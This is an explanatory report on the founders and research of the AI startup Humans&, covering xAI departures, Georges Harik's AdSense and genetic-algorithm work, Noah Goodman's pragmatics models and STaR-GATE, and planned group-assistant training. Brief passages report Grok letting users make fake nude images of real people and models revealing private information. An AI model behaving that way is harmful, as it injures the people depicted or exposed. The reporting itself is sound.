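Starting a company was also a fairly ordinary next step for people with his experience, whether or not they shared an objection to OpenAI. Of the 17 others credited with GPT-4V's post-training, Liam Fedus later co-founded Periodic Labs, which applies AI to science, and Barret Zoph and Luke Metz helped found Thinking Machines Lab with OpenAI's former technology chief, Mira Murati. Thinking Machines raised a $2 billion seed round at a $12 billion valuation in 2025, according to Briefly's *Eric Zelikman, a top AI researcher who departed xAI in September*.

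### Others who left xAI

xAI lost senior people steadily. The table lists the six members of its founding team who had left by mid-February 2026, along with Zelikman and Yuchen He.

| Person | Role at xAI | Left | What is known of the reason or next step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kyle Kosic | Founding engineer | April 2024 | Returned to OpenAI |
| Christian Szegedy | Co-founder | February 2025 | Joined another AI startup |
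| Igor Babuschkin | Co-founder | August 2025 | Started an AI safety fund |
| Eric Zelikman | Early employee | September 2025 | Co-founded Humans& |
| Yuchen He | Researcher | Not public | Co-founded Humans&; no reason given |
| Greg Yang | Co-founder | January 2026 | Stepped back because of illness |
| Tony Wu | Co-founder | February 2026 | Thanked Musk in his farewell |
| Jimmy Ba | Co-founder | February 2026 | Announced it on the same day as Wu |

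Kosic left less than a year after xAI's formal launch and about a month before it announced a $6 billion funding round. Slides that xAI had shown to investors, obtained by Fortune (2024), featured him prominently as a founding member of the team. The Information reported that half of the 12-person founding team had gone once Wu and Ba left on 10 February 2026.

The 12 seem to include Musk, since Fortune counted Kosic among the first 11 employees. That makes it six departures among 11 people in about 31 months. If people leave at a constant rate, 18 months at that rate gives each of them a chance of about 37 percent of leaving:

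1 − (5/11)^(18/31) ≈ 0.37

Founders are not typical employees, and 11 people are too few for a precise estimate. But if more than a third of such people would have left in the time Zelikman stayed, his exit hardly needs a special explanation.

Reporters have given several ordinary reasons for the turnover at xAI. Fortune cites reported tensions in early 2026 over the pace of product development and the technical demands on staff, as xAI tried to catch up with OpenAI's and Anthropic's coding tools. The Information calls Musk an extremely demanding boss who either fires people or makes them miserable enough to quit, and thought this had probably happened again in the week of its report. These accounts concern people who left five months after Zelikman. Conditions may have been similar in 2025, but neither Zelikman nor Yuchen He has publicly complained about them.

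Wu's departure is the most interesting comparison because he was Zelikman's co-author on STaR, under the name Yuhuai Wu, and led xAI's work on reasoning. He left shortly after a scandal over Grok, which had let users create fake nude pictures of real people for weeks until authorities pressured the company. The Decoder's *Half of xAI's co-founders have now left Elon Musk's AI startup* (2026) says the scandal probably had nothing to do with his exit, citing his warm words for Musk.

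The pictures cannot be why Zelikman left either, since he had left months before that scandal. Grok's far-right statements had already drawn attention while he was at xAI, and The Decoder notes that Babuschkin left after them. Zelikman left a month after Babuschkin, but neither he nor Yuchen He has publicly given Grok's behavior as a reason for leaving, and Zelikman still lists his work on the model near the top of his website.

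## Georges Harik, from Google's seventh employee to co-founder

Georges Harik left Google about 20 years before he co-founded Humans&, and before Google started its first deep learning team in 2011, bought DeepMind in 2014 and became part of Alphabet in 2015. Articles that group him with Andi Peng and Eric Zelikman as people who left large AI labs are therefore misleading. Reuters' list of former employers includes Alphabet, which fits Noah Goodman, who had worked at DeepMind, much better than Harik.

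Harik's departure from Google is best dated to 2005, though the sources differ. The Org's *Meet The Team*, an article about Google's early staff, lists him there from 1999 to 2005. His profile on the same site, The Org's *Georges Harik*, says he stopped working as a Google software engineer in September 2003. These can both be right if he changed jobs within the company, and me.sh's *Georges Harik*, another online profile, lists him as directing product management in 2004 and 2005. The Org's profile is also less reliable on dates, because it lists him at the computer maker Silicon Graphics until the end of 1999, when he had already left to join Google.

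Patent Leaderboard's *Georges Harik* lists 82 patents under his name, 72 of them Google's. The latest, from April 2021, covers a way of choosing relevant advertisements that he invented with Jeff Dean and Paul Buchheit, two other early Google engineers. Companies often keep receiving patents on old inventions for many years, so the 2021 date doesn't mean that Harik had returned to Google.

### Messaging and small investments

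After Google, Harik founded imo, a messaging company. Its first product was a website that let people use several instant-messaging services in one window, and the company later built its own network for calls and messages. He was still working there in September 2013, when NBC Bay Area interviewed him for *Google at 15*. He also advised startups in advertising, biotechnology and machine learning, and co-founded hslabs, which the World Economic Forum's *Georges Harik* describes as an open-source AI research lab.

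He also became an angel investor, putting his own money into young companies. NFX's *Georges Harik*, a profile on a site for founders seeking money, lists 48 investments and gives his usual range as $10,000 to $500,000, with a preferred amount of $100,000. me.sh puts his typical investment lower, at up to $25,000. These amounts are much smaller than the round he would co-lead in January 2026.

### Who deserves credit at Google

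Investors' summaries of Harik's years at Google are generous. Ramakrishnan says Harik wrote the business plan for AdWords, the system that sells advertisements beside search results. me.sh calls him co-author of the original product plan, a smaller claim. *Where Google's First 10 Employees Are Now* (2024) credits Salar Kamangar, the ninth employee, with both Google's first business plan and the development of AdWords. Ramakrishnan may have confused the business plan with the product plan. None of these pages is a strong source, but "co-author of the product plan" is the safer description because it allows for Kamangar's contribution.

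Harik's role in AdSense is better documented. AdSense, which Google released in June 2003, puts ads on other people's websites and pays the owners a share of the money. In the first quarter of 2014 it brought in $3.4 billion, or 22 percent of Google's revenue. Steven Levy covered its origins in *In the Plex*, his history of Google. *Google's Second Most Important Algorithm* (2018), from the search blog SEO by the Sea, follows up on Levy's account using the patents and names Harik and Noam Shazeer as the inventors of the ad-matching system. Shazeer later co-wrote the 2017 paper that introduced the transformer, the design behind today's language models.

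Google bought Applied Semantics shortly before the launch and took the name AdSense from it. Some accounts still describe that company's founders as the creators of AdSense, but according to Levy, the technology came from inside Google. Harik's claim is to the matching system, and he shares that claim with others. StationLM, an unsourced summary, credits Buchheit with pioneering advertisements matched to content, and Buchheit does share patents on the subject with Harik, Shazeer and Dean.

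Harik had a managerial role in several other products. He directed Googlettes, a group that ran new projects inside Google as if they were startups. According to Incubator List's *Georges Harik*, his team handled product management and strategy for Gmail, Google Talk, Picasa and the social network Orkut, among others. Buchheit created Gmail. The newsletter Roko's Basilisk also lists Google Docs among Harik's achievements. This is probably a mistake, because Google built Docs largely from Writely, a word processor it bought in March 2006.

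The timing does fit for Android, which Google bought in 2005. NBC Bay Area reported that Harik had persuaded Google's founders to buy it. The station had just interviewed him, so this may be his own account, and histories of Android usually credit Google co-founder Larry Page with the leading role. Harik could well have argued for the deal without making the decision.

### How AdSense matched advertisements to pages

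Matching ads to pages by single words works badly because many words have several meanings. For example, a page about bass fishing shares a word with an ad for bass guitars. Harik and Shazeer's system looked for groups of words that tend to occur on the same pages and treated each group as a concept. They called it Phil, for Probabilistic Hierarchical Inferential Learner. Levy reports that a Google engineer named Phil got tired of receiving emails about the system and begged Harik to change its name.

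A simplified calculation shows how the neighboring words settle the meaning. Suppose the page contains "bass", "lake" and "reel", and that the system knows two concepts, fishing and music. "Bass" is equally common under both. "Lake" is 30 times as common on fishing pages as on music pages, and "reel" five times as common. If the two concepts were equally likely to begin with, the odds in favor of fishing are now

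1 × 30 × 5 = 150 to 1

The multiplication assumes that, within a concept, each word appears independently of the others, which is only roughly true. The real system also had to identify the concepts itself and allow for many of them on one page.

It could describe advertisements in the same way and compare each description with the page's. A simple method is to multiply the page's weight on each concept by the advertisement's weight and add the results. If the page is 0.8 fishing and 0.2 travel, a tackle shop's advertisement at 0.9 fishing and 0.1 travel scores 0.74. An advertisement for lakeside cabins at 0.3 fishing and 0.7 travel scores 0.38, and the one for bass guitars scores zero.

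A good match was worth money because advertisers usually paid only for clicks. An advertiser who offers $1 per click and gets clicks from 0.5 percent of readers brings in half a cent each time the advertisement appears. One who offers 60 cents and gets clicks from 2 percent brings in 1.2 cents. The same classification could help keep airline advertisements off a report of a plane crash, where the words match but the advertisement would be offensive.

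AdSense automated work that salespeople and website owners had done by hand, and Harik has never publicly expressed regret about that. It also gave the owners of small websites an income that would have been too small for a salesperson to arrange. The messaging and email products fit a company that wants to help people work together, but AdSense doesn't show a long-standing objection to automation.

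### The compact genetic algorithm

Before Google, Harik studied programs that imitate evolution. He earned his doctorate in computer science at the University of Michigan, and for much of the 1990s he did research at the Illinois Genetic Algorithms Laboratory under its director, David Goldberg. A genetic algorithm keeps a population of possible solutions to a problem, usually written as strings of ones and zeros. It scores each solution, combines parts of the better ones to make a new generation, and repeats this many times.

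Harik, Fernando Lobo and Goldberg showed in a paper published in 1999 that for simple problems a program could do without the population. Their compact genetic algorithm stores only a list of probabilities, one for each position in the string, all starting at 0.5. At each step it draws two random candidates from those probabilities and scores them. It then changes each probability by this rule:

new pᵢ = old pᵢ + (wᵢ − lᵢ) / n

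Here pᵢ is the probability of a one at position i, and wᵢ and lᵢ are the winner's and loser's values there. The number n sets the step size and corresponds to the size of the population that the list replaces. If the two candidates have the same value at a position, the probability there doesn't change.

Take a machine with four switches. Turning on the first adds 5 to its output, the second adds 3, the third adds 2 and the fourth takes away 1. The program doesn't know this and sees only the total. It draws 1011, which scores 6, and 0110, which scores 5. With n set to 10, the update is:

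| Switch | Winner | Loser | Old probability | New probability | Best setting |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 1 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.6 | On |
| Second | 0 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.4 | On |
| Third | 1 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 | On |
| Fourth | 1 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.6 | Off |

Two of the three changes are in the wrong direction. The winner won only because of its first switch, but the program also moved the probabilities toward its bad settings. Over many contests these errors tend to cancel out, because a candidate with the fourth switch off wins slightly more often than an otherwise similar one with it on. A larger n makes each step smaller, so mistakes do less damage, but the program needs more contests. It stops when every probability has reached 0 or 1.

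A population of 1,000 strings, each 100 positions long, takes 100,000 bits of memory, while the list needs only 100 numbers of about 10 bits each, or 1,000 bits. But the list treats every position separately, so it does badly when two switches help only if both are on. Harik's doctoral work dealt with this harder problem of finding which positions belong together, and he later developed a version of the algorithm that learns such groups.

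### Back to language models

Harik may have returned to research before the current AI boom. Patent Leaderboard lists him as the sole inventor on two patents, one from 2019 on searching text and one from 2020 on compressing data. Compression is closely related to language modeling, because a program that predicts text well can store it in fewer bits. In 2024 he co-wrote Quiet-STaR, which trains a model by comparing its hidden rationales, much as the compact genetic algorithm learned by comparing candidates 25 years earlier.

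Ramakrishnan also mentions recent work on probabilistic programming, a way of writing programs that handle uncertain quantities, and takes all this as proof of continued technical leadership. One paper with six authors is weak evidence of leadership, but it does show that Harik was doing technical work with Zelikman and Goodman at least 18 months before there was a company to invest in.

Aydin Senkut, founder of the investment firm Felicis, describes a much older friendship with Harik in the firm's *Creating AI-Native Human Relationships*. Harik was his engineering manager at Silicon Graphics, and Senkut followed him to Google. When Quiet-STaR came out, Senkut thought the researchers were onto something new. Friendship and joint research therefore largely explain how Harik came to join Humans& and why some of the investors followed him.

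### What Harik has said about his motives

When the company announced its funding in January 2026, Harik said, "It is mostly teams of people collaborating who build amazing things," and added that nobody achieves much alone. The company's launch post opened with nearly the same thought, so the remark is partly a slogan. He also told the New York Times, in a line that Fintool repeats, that many of the investors "are human, and they care where humanity is going". The joke has a serious point, but it is more about the investors' motives than his own.

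Neither remark criticizes Google or explains a resignation. Harik gave a more personal answer in the 2013 interview, when he had no AI company to promote. He told NBC Bay Area that his thrill was "to take something new, and put it into the world", and that former Google employees who stayed active in technology wanted to make a difference. This would explain why Google's seventh employee, who was presumably rich, started again at imo and then at Humans&.

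### A founder on both sides of the deal

A lead investor, the role Harik shared with SV Angel in the seed round, usually negotiates the price and terms, which the others then accept or decline. It often invests the most and may take a seat on the board. This is normally an outsider's job, because the founders are on the other side of the negotiation. Harik was on both sides, and his interest in the price depended on how much he already owned and how much he put in:

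stake after the round = s × P/(P + I) + t × I/(P + I)

In this formula, P is the price put on the company before the new money, I is the amount of new money, s is Harik's share of the company beforehand and t is his share of the new money. He gains from a high price if s is larger than t, as any founder would, and from a low price if t is larger, as any investor would. If s and t are equal, the price doesn't affect his stake.

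Suppose Harik owned 20 percent of the company before it raised $480 million at a pre-money valuation of $4 billion. If he supplied 5 percent of the round, he would own 18.4 percent afterward, or 17.1 percent if the valuation were half as high. If he supplied half of the round, he would own 23.2 percent at the higher valuation and 25.8 percent at the lower one, at the expense of his co-founders.

His record as an investor suggests that his share of the round was small. If all 48 investments that NFX lists were at his preferred $100,000, they would total $4.8 million, or 1 percent of the round. But his early Google shares could have paid for far more, and he might have made an exception for his own company. If his share was small, his main contribution as a lead investor would have been his name and contacts.

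Everyone else has some protection because SV Angel co-led the round and GV and Nvidia were willing to pay the same price. SV Angel isn't a perfectly independent check, though, because its founder, Ron Conway, was an early investor in Google, so he and Harik had moved in the same circle for decades. Most American startups incorporate in Delaware, where the usual safeguard is that a director with a personal interest in a deal discloses it and lets the others vote. Goodwin, which represented Humans& in the financing, has not described how the company handled the conflict.

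The double role can also affect control. Investors in a seed round normally receive preferred shares, which often carry a separate vote on decisions such as selling the company. A founder who holds them can vote in both roles, and might use that to protect the company's original purpose from backers who wanted a quicker profit. Founders also usually earn their ordinary shares over about four years and give up the unearned ones if they leave early, but Harik would keep any shares he bought with cash.

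His interests could also differ from his co-founders' if the company did badly. Under a standard liquidation preference, investors who put in $480 million would receive all the proceeds of a $300 million sale. If Harik had supplied a tenth of the money, he would get $30 million, while founders who had not invested would get nothing. Fintool states, without giving a source, that the round had no such preference, which would remove this difference if true.

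StartupIntros (2026), a funding database, lists SV Angel as the lead investor and Harik as an individual investor. The company's own account of who led the round is more reliable, but the database also lists Igor Babuschkin, the xAI co-founder who left a month before Zelikman, and Yuhuai Wu, Zelikman's co-author on STaR, who was still at xAI when Humans& announced the round. If the list is right, one of xAI's leaders invested in a company that two former xAI researchers had started, which doesn't suggest a bitter split.

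The company has not disclosed how much Harik invested, what he owned before the round or whether he has a seat on the board. It also hasn't explained how he and SV Angel split the work of leading the round, so outsiders can't tell whether he negotiated the price or accepted one SV Angel had set.

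## Noah Goodman, from Stanford and Google DeepMind

Noah Goodman gave up less to start Humans& than Peng or Zelikman did. His X account, noahdgoodman, describes him as a co-founder of the company and a Stanford professor, and lists only Google DeepMind and Uber's AI group as former affiliations. Stanford University's *Noah Goodman*, an undated faculty page, also lists him as a professor of psychology and of computer science. The only frontier AI lab he left was DeepMind, where he had worked part-time.

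### Stanford, Uber and DeepMind

Goodman has a doctorate in mathematics and moved into cognitive science at MIT in 2005. *Curriculum Vitae of Noah D. Goodman* dates his first Stanford professorship to 2010 and still lists him as an associate professor. The CV includes papers up to 2025, but its list of posts omits Uber and DeepMind, so it doesn't show when he worked at either.

Goodman had earlier worked at Uber AI Labs while teaching at Stanford, according to a post he wrote with Fritz Obermeyer on Uber's site. In the late 2010s the two led the development of Pyro, a programming language for models that work with probabilities. Uber released Pyro as open source in November 2017 and later placed it with the Linux Foundation.

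Goodman announced on X on 24 March 2024 that he had taken a part-time role at DeepMind in AI safety and alignment, research on keeping AI systems from doing harm and getting them to do what people intend. Anca Dragan had announced two days earlier that she would lead that work at DeepMind, and Goodman thought it "a good time to mention" his own role, so he may have started somewhat earlier. LawZero's *Noah Goodman*, a biography published by an AI safety nonprofit, calls him a research scientist at DeepMind since 2024, focusing on safety and language model post-training. SCAI's *Noah Goodman*, a contributor page dated 26 April 2025, calls him a research engineer there. LawZero's description is more detailed and probably better.

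He therefore seems to have left DeepMind between late April 2025 and the launch of Humans& in January 2026. LawZero opened in June 2025, so its biography of him would narrow his departure to the second half of that year if it was up to date when published, though biographies are often out of date.

Goodman left only a part-time research job at Google DeepMind and kept the Stanford post he had held throughout. He may have taken leave from teaching, since professors can do so and keep their titles. The DeepMind job also fits the usual account of the founders poorly, because it concerned the safety of AI models, and nothing he has published about it mentions replacing workers.

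### What he has said about his reasons

Goodman has not publicly explained why he left DeepMind. In his post of 20 January 2026, he named his four co-founders and described a lab that would bring people together and "empower the better angels of our nature". He ended by saying "humanity needs a humanist AI". This is a generic reason for starting Humans&.

Goodman came closest to criticizing other labs on 1 November 2025, when he shared a post by Zelikman and added, "help us build?" Zelikman had written that AI "thinking for 1000 hours" and coming back with an answer would not solve humanity's biggest challenges. He expected the solutions to come from many people working together, helped by AI that understood their different skills, goals and values. The post resembles Peng's later complaint about models that run for 50 hours, but the argument is Zelikman's, neither man named a company, and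 both were recruiting.

Goodman may be interested in the company's subject because he has spent well over a decade studying how people work out what someone else means, often from very few words.

### The Rational Speech Acts model

Suppose a blue square, a blue circle and a green square are on a table, and a speaker limited to one word says "blue". The word fits two of the objects, but most people would lean towards the square, because a speaker who meant the only circle could have said "circle". Philosophers had described this sort of reasoning for decades. In *Predicting Pragmatic Reasoning in Language Games*, Frank and Goodman (2012) turned it into a mathematical model that makes numerical predictions, now called the Rational Speech Acts (RSA) model.

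The model has three parts. The literal listener knows what words mean and nothing else. Hearing word w, this listener divides the probability equally among the objects it fits:

L₀(o | w) = 1/|w| if w is true of object o, and 0 otherwise

Here |w| is the number of objects that the word fits. The speaker has an object in mind and prefers words that would lead a literal listener to it:

S(w | o) ∝ exp(α · [log L₀(o | w) − D(w)])

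The symbol ∝ means that the speaker's probabilities are in these proportions and add up to 1. D(w) is the cost of a word, which might be higher for a long or unusual one. The speaker parameter, α, sets how consistently the speaker chooses the best word. At 0 the speaker ignores how informative the words are, and at a very high value always picks the best one. The pragmatic listener then reasons backward from the word to the object:

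L₁(o | w) = S(w | o) · P(o) / Σ S(w | o′) · P(o′)

P(o) is the prior, the probability before the speaker says anything that they will refer to that object, and the sum covers all the objects on the table. This is Bayes' rule, the standard way to update a probability on new evidence, which here is the speaker's choice of word.

With equal priors, no word penalties and α set to 1, the speaker chooses each fitting word with probability proportional to 1/|w|. The first four columns of numbers show the speaker's choices, and the last shows the pragmatic listener's conclusion.

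| Object | "blue" | "green" | "square" | "circle" | Probability after hearing "blue" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blue square | 1/2 | 0 | 1/2 | 0 | 0.6 |
| Blue circle | 1/3 | 0 | 0 | 2/3 | 0.4 |
| Green square | 0 | 2/3 | 1/3 | 0 | 0 |

For the blue circle, "circle" leads a literal listener to the right object every time and "blue" only half the time, so the speaker says "circle" twice as often. For the blue square, both fitting words are equally vague. The pragmatic listener compares the two ways in which "blue" could have come up:

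(1/2) / (1/2 + 1/3) = 0.6

A literal listener would have stayed at 0.5. A more careful speaker makes the inference stronger. With α at 4, someone who meant the circle would say "blue" only once in 17 times, and the probability of the blue square rises to 0.89. The prior can also reverse the conclusion. If the circle stands out, and people refer to it half the time and to each square a quarter of the time, the probability of the blue square falls to 0.43.

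### The test on people

Frank and Goodman tested the model with 745 people recruited online in the United States. Each person saw three objects that differed in two respects, such as color and shape, and placed bets totaling 100. One group of 206 bet on which word a speaker would use for a marked object. Another 263 people heard a word and bet on which object the speaker meant.

The remaining 276 participants were told that the speaker had used a word they didn't know, and they still had to bet on an object. Their answers measured how much each object stood out, and Frank and Goodman used them as the prior. The researchers varied how many objects shared the target's features, which gave seven types of arrangement. They counted only one trial per person so that nobody could learn the game by repetition.

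The bets on words correlated with the model's speaker at 0.98, where 1 would be a perfect match. The bets on objects correlated with the pragmatic listener at 0.99. The second figure slightly overstates the model's accuracy because some of its predictions were 0 or 100, and these were easy to get right, since people who hear "blue" won't bet on a green object. Without those cases the correlation was still high, at 0.87. The prior, which measured what stood out to people who hadn't understood the word, didn't explain the result by itself. It correlated with the listeners' bets at only 0.19.

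But the prior and the dictionary meaning together may explain nearly all of it. In *Reevaluating pragmatic reasoning in language games*, Sikos, Venhuizen and colleagues (2021) compared RSA with a simpler model, a literal listener that also accounted for which objects stood out. Over three experiments, RSA fitted listeners' bets well, but no better than the simpler model. They agreed that speakers chose informative words, but found that listeners rarely took that into account.

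The example above helps explain how this could happen. If the circle stands out as described, a literal listener with that prior gives the blue square a probability of 0.33, while the pragmatic listener gives it 0.43. People's bets are noisy, so a 10-point difference in some arrangements is easy to miss. *High Performance on a Pragmatic Task May Not Be the Result of Successful Reasoning*, a 2023 paper, takes the objection further and argues for asking participants how they reached their answers, since a model can fit those answers closely even if people didn't reason the way it describes.

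The best reply is that a literal listener can't explain some other findings. In *Beliefs About the Speaker's Reasoning Ability Influence Pragmatic Interpretation*, a 2025 study with children and adults as speakers, people's interpretations depended on how well they thought the speaker could reason. A listener who relied only on word meanings and on which objects stood out would have no reason to treat child and adult speakers differently.

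RSA also applies to ordinary language. If a teacher says "some of the students passed", the sentence is literally true even if all of them did. A literal listener who thought it equally likely that all or only some had passed would stay undecided. Under the same assumptions as before, RSA gives a probability of 0.75 that not everyone passed, because a teacher whose whole class had passed would probably have said "all". Researchers have used related models for exaggeration, irony and metaphor. The objection by Sikos and colleagues is therefore a good reason to doubt the 2012 experiment as evidence about listeners, but a weaker reason to doubt the general idea.

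### Training a model to ask

A listener who gives the blue square a probability of 0.6 and has to guess will be wrong 40% of the time. In real life the listener can ask, "The square one?" The basic RSA model doesn't include clarifying questions, and in 2024 Goodman's group trained a language model to ask them.

Andukuri, Fränken and colleagues (2024), in *STaR-GATE*, start from requests that leave out something important. A person who asks for a pasta recipe may be a vegetarian or may love lasagna, and a model that answers at once has to guess or give a recipe for nobody in particular. The second half of the name comes from an earlier method, co-developed by Goodman, in which a model questions a user in ordinary language to find out what they want. That method relied on instructions to an existing model. STaR-GATE changes the model itself, with a loop borrowed from STaR:

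1. The researchers took 550 everyday requests from a public dataset, such as how to prepare for a job interview. GPT-4 wrote 110 short descriptions of imaginary people.
2. GPT-4 saw a person's description together with a request and wrote an ideal answer for that person.
3. A small open model, Mistral 7B, saw only the request and asked up to three questions. A larger open model played the user and answered from the description. They held ten such conversations for each pairing of a person and a request.
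4. A program kept the conversation that made the ideal answer most probable, according to the original version of the small model.
5. The researchers fine-tuned that original version on the questions from the conversations they had kept, and on the answers that the current version gave at the end of them.
6. The improved model held new conversations, about different requests and with different people, and the loop repeated.

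One of the imaginary people is Zara, an astrophysicist at a research station in the Andes. Her ideal answer about job interviews tells her to brush up on her latest research. A question about her occupation makes that answer much easier to predict, and a question about her favorite food doesn't. The training objective is

J = Σ E[ log p(g | t, s) ]

where g is the ideal answer, t the request and s the conversation. E is the average over the conversations the model might have, and the sum covers every pairing of request and person. Small improvements add up quickly in this score. If a conversation makes each word of a 100-word answer 10 percent more probable, the whole answer becomes almost 14,000 times as probable.

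GPT-4 then compared the trained model's final answers with the original model's, for requests and people not used in training. After two rounds of training, it chose the trained model's answer 72 percent of the time. With about 300 comparisons, chance could account for a few percentage points, but not for the difference from 50 percent.

The paper's title credits the questions for the improvement, but a further test makes that doubtful. Andukuri and colleagues let the original model write the final answers after the trained model had asked the questions. GPT-4 then preferred the result only 57 percent of the time after two rounds, and 50 percent after three. Much of the improvement therefore came from learning to use what the user had said, which is also useful and perhaps the harder part of a conversation.

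Step 5 was essential. When the researchers trained the model only on questions, it lost the ability to answer and kept asking questions. When they trained it on GPT-4's ideal answers, it started to invent facts about the user, such as Zara's job, because those answers contained details that the user had never mentioned.

### Imaginary users

No real person took part in these conversations. GPT-4 wrote the descriptions and the ideal answers and chose the winners, so the 72 percent partly measures how well a small model learned to match GPT-4's preferences. The result also depended on which model played the user. With two weaker models in that role, the best scores were 65 and 62 percent. The researchers recommend training with several different simulated users, which would probably help, though all of them would still be language models.

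The reliance on GPT-4 may be easier to fix. In an exploratory test, the researchers used one small open model, Llama 3 8B, to write the ideal answers, ask the questions and play the user. It reached 65 percent after one round, compared with 66 percent when GPT-4 supplied the ideal answers.

The model playing the user could also see the user's whole description, which the researchers had asked GPT-4 to keep under ten sentences, so it could look up what the user wanted. Real people may not know what they want from a new job until they have turned one down. The researchers also fixed the number of questions in advance, spread evenly between one and three, so the model asking them practiced what to ask but never had to decide whether to ask. Some of the requests, such as one about the advantages of leasing a car, hardly need a clarifying question.

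That decision matters a great deal to users. In a simple version of it, a question is worth asking if

p₁ − p₀ > c

where p₀ is the chance that an immediate answer suits the user, p₁ is the chance after one question, and c is the cost of the user's time and patience on the same scale. Suppose c is 0.1. If an immediate wine recommendation would suit 60 percent of users and a recommendation after one question would suit 90 percent, the model should ask. If the immediate one would already suit 85 percent, it should just answer. STaR-GATE has no equivalent of c.

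### Answering well and asking badly

The founders of Humans& complain that chatbots are good at answering questions but bad at asking them, and Goodman's research supports their explanation of the cause. Labs commonly train chatbots on people's preferences between single replies. A person who compares a wine recommendation with a question about the sauce will often choose the recommendation, because it already contains an answer, while the question can only lead to one. Andukuri and colleagues cite earlier work by Omar Shaikh and colleagues, who found that models attempted fewer follow-up questions the more of this training they received. Zelikman made much the same point about single turns when he explained his plans in October 2025.

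*Modeling Future Conversation Turns to Teach LLMs to Ask Clarifying Questions* (2024) addresses the problem in training, where it starts. Its method judges a question by the answer it leads to after a simulated user has replied. If asking about the sauce leads to a better wine recommendation, the question gets credit for it. Models trained this way gave better answers to ambiguous factual questions than models trained on ratings of the first reply alone.

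*Socratic Students* (2025) extends the idea to learning. In it, a student model questions a teacher model about mathematics and programming problems. Students that could ask questions did much better than those that only received fixed help, and further training improved the questions of smaller models. These results are encouraging, but the teacher in these tests knows the answer, while a person seeking career advice often doesn't.

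Goodman's own findings also suggest a limit to the complaint. In September 2024 he posted on X that language models were good at explaining reactions such as a partner's anger at being given flowers, and he called the result "superhuman affective cognition". A year later Zelikman described models as weak at understanding emotions. Both men could be right, because a model may interpret a quarrel well when the story supplies the relevant facts, yet fail to notice when a fact is missing and ask for it tactfully. If that is where chatbots fail, labs would mostly need to change what they reward.

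That remedy also doesn't settle how much of the work is left to people. In STaR-GATE, a single user answers up to three questions, and then the model writes everything. A group would need something more, because its members may want different things and may not agree on what their words mean. Goodman has also run experiments on how groups of people settle on shared ways of referring to things, including one that his CV lists as *Two's company but six is a crowd*.

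The training didn't require its own company, at least at this scale. Four Stanford researchers produced STaR-GATE using a small open model, and they thanked Zelikman for his comments. It appeared in March 2024, the month Goodman announced his job at DeepMind, so he was able to do this research while working for one of the large labs.

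## What Humans&amp; said it would train, and what it released

In January 2026 Humans& said it would work on long-horizon and multi-agent reinforcement learning and on memory, and would design its model and product together. Its investors described the plan more broadly. Scale Venture Partners wrote that the company was training models "from the ground up" to help people work out what they want, propose plans and negotiate tradeoffs. Felicis wrote of a wider use of reinforcement learning, with "co-creation at the center". Nobody outside the company could try any of this yet.

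### Six friends choose a dinner

Suppose six friends are choosing among three options for dinner. Emma is a vegetarian. Farid works on Saturdays and would have to leave early on Sunday. The numbers are how satisfied each person would be, from 0 to 1.

| Person | Saturday, steakhouse | Sunday, pizzeria | Thursday, Lebanese restaurant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 1.0 | 0.9 | 0.7 |
| Ben | 1.0 | 0.9 | 0.7 |
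| Chloe | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.7 |
| Dev | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.7 |
| Emma | 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| Farid | 0 | 0.4 | 0.8 |
| Average | 0.65 | 0.78 | 0.75 |

If Ana asks an ordinary chatbot to pick a date and a place, it answers at once and she rates the answer. Her favorite is the steakhouse on Saturday, so she rates that answer highest. Emma and Farid never rate anything. A model that learns from many ratings like Ana's will get better at pleasing the person typing.

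Long-horizon RL would score the whole process after the dinner. One possible reward is

R = (1/6) Σ uᵢ − c × m

where uᵢ is the satisfaction of person i, m is the number of extra messages the assistant sends, and c is the cost of each one in time and patience. Let c be 0.01. An assistant that books the steakhouse without asking anyone else gets 0.65. One that sends eight more messages and settles on Sunday gets 0.70. It would still come out slightly ahead after 13 messages, but not after 14, so the assistant has a reason to ask questions and also a reason to stop.

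The training program then has to determine which of the eight messages helped. It could go back to one point in the conversation and simulate 20 continuations, ten in which the assistant asks who works on weekends and ten in which it doesn't. If the first ten average 0.74 and the other ten 0.66, the question gets credit for 0.08. Running that many conversations to judge one message is a large part of why this kind of training is expensive.

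Multi-agent RL accounts for how the friends react to one another. Farid may not want to object once four people have cheered for Saturday, so the assistant might learn more by asking each person privately first. Ana may also exaggerate. If she says she can't come on Sunday or Thursday, and the assistant counts her as 0 for both, the averages for those days drop to 0.63 and Saturday wins. Allan Gibbard and Mark Satterthwaite proved in the 1970s that if a rule always picks one winner and any of three or more options can win, then either one person dictates the result or somebody can sometimes gain by misreporting what they want. Training therefore can't make the assistant cheat-proof, but simulated friends who keep quiet or exaggerate could teach it to check what each person wants.

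When the group plans its next dinner, an assistant that remembers Emma's diet and Farid's shifts can skip several questions. A reward that covers a series of dinners would teach it to remember such facts. It also has to learn when to keep them private. If Farid has told it privately that he can't afford the steakhouse, it should take that into account without telling the others. Niloofar Mireshghallah, who joined Humans& from Meta, had studied this problem. In *Can LLMs Keep a Secret?* (2023), Mireshghallah and colleagues found that GPT-4 revealed private information in 39 percent of the situations where a person would have withheld it, and ChatGPT in 57 percent. Those models are old now, but an assistant that talks to six people has many more chances to make this mistake than one that talks to Ana alone.

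The reward formula also explains why the company wanted to design the model and product together. The formula requires a satisfaction score from all six people, and a plain text box collects only Ana's. An app with private replies and a short question the morning after could collect the rest. I would call this the most practical part of the plan if it did not also create a risk. A group that agrees in five messages uses the app less than one that needs fifty, so a company that measures its success by use could end up rewarding longer discussions.

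### Tasks without an answer key

Several early employees, including Mireshghallah and Alexis Ross, explained publicly why they had joined. Ross came from MIT, where Ross had studied how a model can adapt its teaching to a student's misconceptions. Saurabh Shah came from the Allen Institute for AI (Ai2), a nonprofit in Seattle, where he had worked on its open language models, Olmo. eWeek lists Meta, OpenAI, MIT, Ai2 and the startup Reflection among the places team members came from. It also says the team has already released products used by billions of people, which can only refer to their work for previous employers.

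The argument for the new company's research is that many human tasks, including planning the dinner, have no single verified answer. Four of the six friends like Saturday's steakhouse best, so it wins a majority vote. Sunday has the highest average score. Thursday is the best choice if the aim is to leave nobody badly off, because everyone's score is at least 0.7. All three rules are defensible, so STaR would have no known answer to check against. Engineers could choose one rule and train on it, but the model would then apply their idea of fairness to groups that might prefer another.

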